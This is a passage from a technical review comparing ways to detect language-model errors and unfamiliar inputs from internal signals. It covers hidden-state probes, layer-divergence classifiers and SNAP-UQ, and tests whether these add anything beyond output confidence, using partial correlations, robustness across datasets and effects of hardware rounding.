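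In the table, "untested" means that none of the studies named so far tested that combination directly. The last column includes encoder-decoders such as PEGASUS.

| Signal | Text encoders | Vision transformers | Text generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | For errors, behind distance on whole texts and ahead on single tokens | Strong baseline for errors; about half of OOD images pass | Useful for answers and translations, weak for summaries, unstable for agents |
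| Layer-by-layer predictions | Untested as a monitor | Averaging layers helped a CLIP model and did little for supervised ones | Wrong answers settle slightly later, usually with a weak correlation |
| Feature stability across layers | BLOOD beat energy on all eight datasets with ELECTRA and three with RoBERTa | BLOOD slightly ahead of energy on one dataset and behind on another | Chain-of-Embedding better than chance on some models and worse on others |
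| Distance from training features | Strong on unrelated requests, weak on new classes that resemble known ones | Best average OOD detection once features have equal length | Strong on unfamiliar topics in summarisation, behind perplexity on a small decoder, six extra points of detection in MOOD |
| Attention patterns | Better error detection with BERT, but only with a trained predictor | Untested | RAUQ slightly ahead of token entropy on average |
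| Consistency over a stream | Untested | Entropy test detected corrupted images; TCUQ's signals untested | Detectors missed most declines in long conversations; TCUQ's signals untested |

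## What internal signals add to output confidence, and how trained probes compare

Most of the results so far measure how well an internal signal detects errors by itself. But every forward pass already provides output confidence, so an operator needs to know whether the signal still helps predict errors once confidence is known. A signal can have a high AUROC and add nothing to confidence, because inputs that flatten the output distribution may also produce unusual hidden states. A score based on those hidden states then repeats information that output confidence already provides.

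### Holding confidence fixed

The most direct test would compare right and wrong answers that have exactly the same confidence, but few answers do. Partial rank correlation approximates it. Let $r_{SL}$ be the rank correlation between the signal and the model's loss, $r_{SD}$ the one between the signal and output doubt, and $r_{LD}$ the one between loss and doubt. Then

$$r_{SL\cdot D}=\frac{r_{SL}-r_{SD}\,r_{LD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SD}^2)(1-r_{LD}^2)}}.$$

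This equals the correlation between the prediction errors from two straight-line fits, one predicting the loss ranks from doubt and the other predicting the signal ranks from doubt. The table gives invented ranks for five tokens, where 5 is the highest loss, doubt or signal.

| Token | Loss | Output doubt | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
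| 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Both signals have a rank correlation of 0.4 with the loss, and doubt has one of 0.8. Signal A also has a correlation of 0.5 with doubt, so the numerator is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0 and A adds nothing. Signal B has a correlation of −0.1 with doubt, and its partial correlation is 0.80. (Five tokens are far too few to trust such a number.)

The result depends on which measure of confidence the test controls for. If it controls only for maximum probability, a signal can pass just by tracking entropy, which is equally easy to compute from the output.

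### A confidence-controlled test of 14 models

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) applied this test to linear probes, using text from Wikipedia. Each probe computes one weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, usually from a middle layer. It is trained to predict whether a token's loss is higher than expected from the maximum probability and the length of the hidden state.

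Controlling for those two quantities removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's raw correlation with loss across 14 models, with individual models ranging from 44% to 76%. The table shows the correlation that remained in three models as the controls became stricter.

| Control | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Maximum probability and length | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
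| The same, plus entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

The last row is the fairer comparison for a monitor that already computes entropy. Qwen has the strongest raw signal of the three, but only 0.103 remains in that row. Carmichael treats values up to 0.15 as close to what a meaningless probe could produce, although that cutoff was set for the two standard controls.

On GPT-2, Carmichael also tried four statistics that need no training. Their partial correlations were −0.002 for the length of the hidden state, −0.010 for the sum of its squared values, −0.057 for the share of active units and −0.110 for the entropy of the activations. All four did much worse than a learned probe at the same layer, which kept 0.282. The first two results are less informative than the other two, because the test already controls for length and the sum of squares is just the squared length.

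None of the four statistics compares layers, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about layer-by-layer divergence, prediction depth or cosine paths. It does show that a simple summary of one hidden state can omit information that a learned direction captures.

### Models where little remains

The signal nearly vanished in some models. Under the standard controls, the remaining signal was 0.286 in Llama 3.2 1B but only about 0.09 in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the Pythia family, whose models share the same training data and a similar training procedure, it was about 0.10 in three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the other six. Larger nonlinear probes did not recover the missing signal.

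Within Pythia, there is good evidence that architecture is linked to whether training preserves the signal, but Carmichael's conclusion that architecture determines this is too strong. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, attention heads and dimensions, yet the signal after training was 0.313 in Mistral and 0.093 in Llama. The signal also fluctuated during training. In Pythia 1.4B, it was 0.314 early on, 0.113 after 32,000 steps, 0.214 after 64,000 and 0.106 at the end. Each architecture has only one training run, apart from a repeat of the 1.4B model on deduplicated data, so it is hard to know how much the final value would vary between runs.

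Good predictions do not guarantee a readable signal. Pythia 1.4B predicted text better than Pythia 1B but kept less than half as much of the signal. An operator should therefore check the exact model in use.

### One error in eight

Carmichael measured how many errors a probe would catch beyond those caught by output confidence, which a partial correlation doesn't show. The test flagged the worst-scoring 20% of cases under each method, using three instruction-tuned models on reading comprehension, medical exam questions and TruthfulQA. In seven of the nine model-task combinations, errors that only the probe flagged made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors.

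Catching errors that confidence misses does not by itself show that a probe is useful, because a random score would also catch many of them. On GPT-2, where an "error" was any token with above-median loss, the random score caught 13.0% of all errors that confidence missed, compared with 14.9% for the probe. Since flagging at random would catch 20% of any set of errors, the 13.0% implies that confidence missed 65% of all errors. The probe caught about 23% of those.

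Carmichael did not compute random baselines for the three question sets. For Qwen on the medical questions, the probe's 13.4% beats chance only if confidence caught more than a third of the errors. Running both monitors also flags more cases than running one, so a better comparison would let confidence alone flag as many cases as the two together, particularly since confidence was more precise than the probe at every flag rate.

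The probe also performed close to chance on fluent falsehoods in TruthfulQA, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57. This may be because it was trained to predict loss, which is high for surprising words, and a common misconception may contain none.

The choice of text also affected the results. Probes trained on Wikipedia kept 45% to 75% of their partial correlation when tested on general web text. Probes trained directly on web text did worse, with partial correlations below zero for five of seven models.

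### Additional information about whole answers

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much adding a hidden-state probe's score to a baseline changed AUROC on complete answers. The baseline combined the question, the answer text, token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and agreement between repeated samples.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
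|---|---|---|
| Recalling cybersecurity identifiers | +0.002 | +0.004 |
| Multiple-choice cybersecurity questions | +0.029 | +0.060 |

All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. The recall task left almost no room for improvement, because an answer counted as wrong if it named a nonexistent identifier, and the identifier's text alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. When the multiple-choice baseline also included the model's full response, Llama's gain fell to 0.039. These gains are over a trained baseline that uses resampling, so hidden states might add more to a single-pass confidence score.

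Llama gained about twice as much as Qwen on multiple-choice questions, although Carmichael had found a substantial signal in Qwen 2.5 7B and almost none in Llama 3.1 8B. The results don't contradict each other, because the model versions and prediction targets differ. They suggest that a weak signal for token loss doesn't rule out detecting wrong answers.

Difficulty is another thing to control for. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. A probe applied to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. The test included only responses that had not yet stated an answer.

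Much of that advantage could come from recognising hard puzzles. On 1,164 new questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the puzzle predicted success about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to that combination raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no gain. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that the length of the reasoning and the form of the answer can also help a probe score well.

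Kirin therefore compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. The probe rated the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had detected more than question difficulty. But a fine-tuned language model that read only the text did about as well, which means much of the information was already in the text.

### What SNAP-UQ learns about the next layer

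The probes above learn from labelled answers or from the loss on real text. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) instead trains small heads to predict the output of the network's next layer. These are auxiliary heads, but training them needs no labels beyond those used for the classifier.

At two chosen depths, a head receives a compressed version of the previous layer's output. It predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each of the $d$ numbers $a_i$ in the next layer's output. The score is the average squared error, measured in standard deviations:

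$$e=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

Suppose a head predicts means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, and the layer produces 3 and 3. The errors are 2 and 1 standard deviations, so the score, which is the average of their squares, is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. If the predictions fit familiar inputs well, those inputs score about 1 on average.

Training improves on a raw cosine between layers. If a layer rotates every familiar input by 60 degrees, their cosine is always low, but the head learns to predict the rotation and gives them a low surprise score. The score also differs from the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how typical a feature vector is regardless of the layer before it. However, an odd input can still score low if it passes through the layers in a predictable way.

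On a mix of ordinary and corrupted inputs, SNAP-UQ detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90 for handwritten digits, 0.94 for spoken keywords and 0.87 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.75, 0.90 and 0.84 for the plain network's confidence. The recommended version of SNAP-UQ combines layer surprise with maximum probability and margin, using weights fitted on labelled examples, so these results do not isolate what layer surprise adds.

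The baseline values are identical to those in the TCUQ paper, so the doubts about that paper's figures apply here too. SNAP-UQ also appears to run faster than the plain network on the larger chip, taking 52 milliseconds per spoken keyword instead of 60, even though it does extra work. Lamaakal and colleagues say they compiled it with fused operations, which may explain the difference.

The main experiments use small convolutional networks, but the idea should also apply to a transformer's pooled token with few extra weights. At a width of 4,096, a linear head with its input compressed to 64 numbers would need about 0.8 million weights, including those for the compression. It is unknown whether this approach would detect errors that output confidence misses.

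### Classifiers trained on differences between layers

Two recent methods compare a model's layers and train a classifier on the comparisons. *Between the Layers Lies the Truth* (Badash, Belinkov and Freiman, 2026) applies softmax directly to each hidden state, then computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between every ordered pair of layers. This differs from the logit lens because the resulting "probabilities" are over the dimensions of the hidden state, not possible answers. A 32-layer model yields 1,024 numbers, compared with 4,096 in one hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B. The method then trains a set of small decision trees on labelled answers to detect which patterns accompany mistakes.

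The table compares this classifier with a linear probe. Positive numbers mean that the classifier's AUPRC was higher, in percentage points.

| Model | Same task as in training | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +2.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +1.35 |

Reducing the hidden states to layer comparisons slightly worsened results on familiar tasks and slightly improved them on new ones. The method also did slightly better than the probe when Qwen's weights were compressed to four bits, with an average AUPRC of 0.820 against 0.800.

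Badash and colleagues also report large gains in the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. They subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.75 on this scale, but the table for the compressed model lists averages of 0.37 for their classifier and 0.32 for the probe. Either both are much worse than always predicting 50%, or the table lists the error without subtracting it from 1, in which case the probe is better. The AUPRC results are easier to interpret.

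They leave entropy and margin out of their main comparison because they consider output scores brittle when the data changes. That possible weakness is a reason to include entropy and margin in the transfer test, where they might still have beaten both trained methods.

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) uses the cosine distance between neighbouring layers, which is similar to the untrained stability scores. A trained network combines these distances with the hidden states and with changes from one token to the next. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3-8B, the full method had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.701 for changes between layers alone, 0.668 for the best single-layer probe and 0.558 for output entropy.

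So the changes between layers seem to contain useful information that a trained network can extract. However, the test set was small, with 15% of 817 questions, or about 123. If half the answers were wrong, the 95% margin of error around 0.755 would be roughly 0.09, so the lead over semantic entropy (0.741) could be due to chance. The lead over output entropy is much larger, but Badu only compares the two signals and doesn't test whether layer changes still help among answers with equal output entropy.

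Output-based scores may be a better choice than even a good probe for reporting probabilities. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve mapping scores to the probability of being correct, generally gave output-based scores a lower calibration error than probes. However, a linear probe had the best Brier score.

### Probes outside their training data

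Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of robustness in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, training more than 2,000 probes on question answering and summarisation and then testing them on data increasingly unlike their training sets. Their untrained baseline was the probability of the whole answer.

The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

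| Training data | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Attention probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

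Training helped only when the training data matched the test data. When the two came from different sources, the middle-layer probe lost more than half its advantage over random rejection, even if the task was still question answering. Across both models tested, only one trained method beat answer probability on short answers outside its training data. That method was a hybrid that already included answer probability, and it scored 0.59 against 0.57.

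Stacey and colleagues found that the hidden states still contained information about correctness. Probes trained on the new data could recover it, but the old probes used the wrong direction. Middle layers were more reliable than early or final ones after a shift, although most layers performed similarly on familiar data. Averaging over the response tokens also helped outside the training data, giving a mean ratio of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for the last response token alone. The difference was much smaller on familiar data, where the ratios were 0.58 and 0.57.

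On long answers, Llama's answer probability was no better than random, scoring −0.01. The middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on familiar data but only 0.03 to 0.12 on other data. A probe trained on another language model's judgements scored −0.08 even on familiar long answers when the test used an automatic measure of factual consistency. Some apparent failures to generalise may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as correct.

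A proposed hybrid of the probe and answer probability uses the Mahalanobis distance to estimate how unfamiliar an input is, and shifts weight from the probe to answer probability as the distance grows. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and at least 0.57 everywhere else. It did poorly on long answers because the confidence score it fell back on didn't work. It also ranks each answer against the whole test set, so a live monitor would need a stored reference sample.

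### Changes caused by the hardware

The same question can give a probe different inputs, because graphics processors round numbers and may add them in a different order depending on how many requests they handle at once. Khatri (2026) measured this effect in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* by running 768 probes at several batch sizes and numerical precisions. The probes classified film reviews and spam, not model errors.

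Only 0.076% of a probe's verdicts changed when it read the prompt. After 20 generated tokens, 2.8% changed, nearly all because the model had written different text. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the tokens differed and 0.15% where they matched. By that point, changing only the batch size had led the model to a different token in 25% of cases in a common 16-bit format and in none in 32-bit arithmetic.

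New mistakes and new correct verdicts nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points and did not reflect most of the changes. To reproduce an alarm, an operator should therefore save the generated text and run the monitor on it rather than generate the answer again.

Untrained signals have the same problem when the text changes, and some may be more sensitive than probes even when the text stays the same. Khatri found that rounding changed about 5% of the ten nearest neighbours in the 16-bit format, which could affect nearest-neighbour distances. It also changed the model's top next token in 2.1% of cases, 15 times as often as it changed a probe's classification. Prediction depth and persistence depend on the top token at every layer, so rounding could change them too when tokens are nearly tied, although Khatri did not test either.

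### Labels, overfitting and the missing test

Trained probes are best suited to stable applications with many answers already checked for correctness, especially if the answers are long and output confidence is useless. Training also establishes whether high or low values of a signal indicate a wrong answer, which untrained path scores such as Chain-of-Embedding do not establish.

An untrained signal makes more sense than a trained probe when labels are scarce or the inputs keep changing. It is not fitted to labels, so it cannot pick up patterns specific to one dataset, such as long questions tending to be hard. But the choice of design can still overfit. A researcher who tries 32 layers, three ways of pooling and both signs has 192 versions to choose from, and the one that scores best on a small test set may do so by chance.

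Stacey and colleagues' results support using answer probability as the default for short answers, but they are not evidence for untrained signals in general, since layer divergence and hidden-state paths could fail under the same shifts. Carmichael directly tested whether trained probes can add to output confidence on tokens, and Li and colleagues did so on answers. There is no equivalent test of SNAP-UQ, the two classifiers based on layer differences, or untrained measures of divergence, persistence or cosine similarity.

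An operator could run that test on an existing model by recording output confidence and the internal signal for a sample of answers, having people check the answers, and computing the partial correlation between the signal and error, controlling for output confidence. With 400 checked answers, the correlation's standard error is about 0.05, so a true value of 0.1 would be only just distinguishable from zero. The operator would therefore need several hundred labels to show that an untrained signal is worth adding, even though computing the signal requires none.
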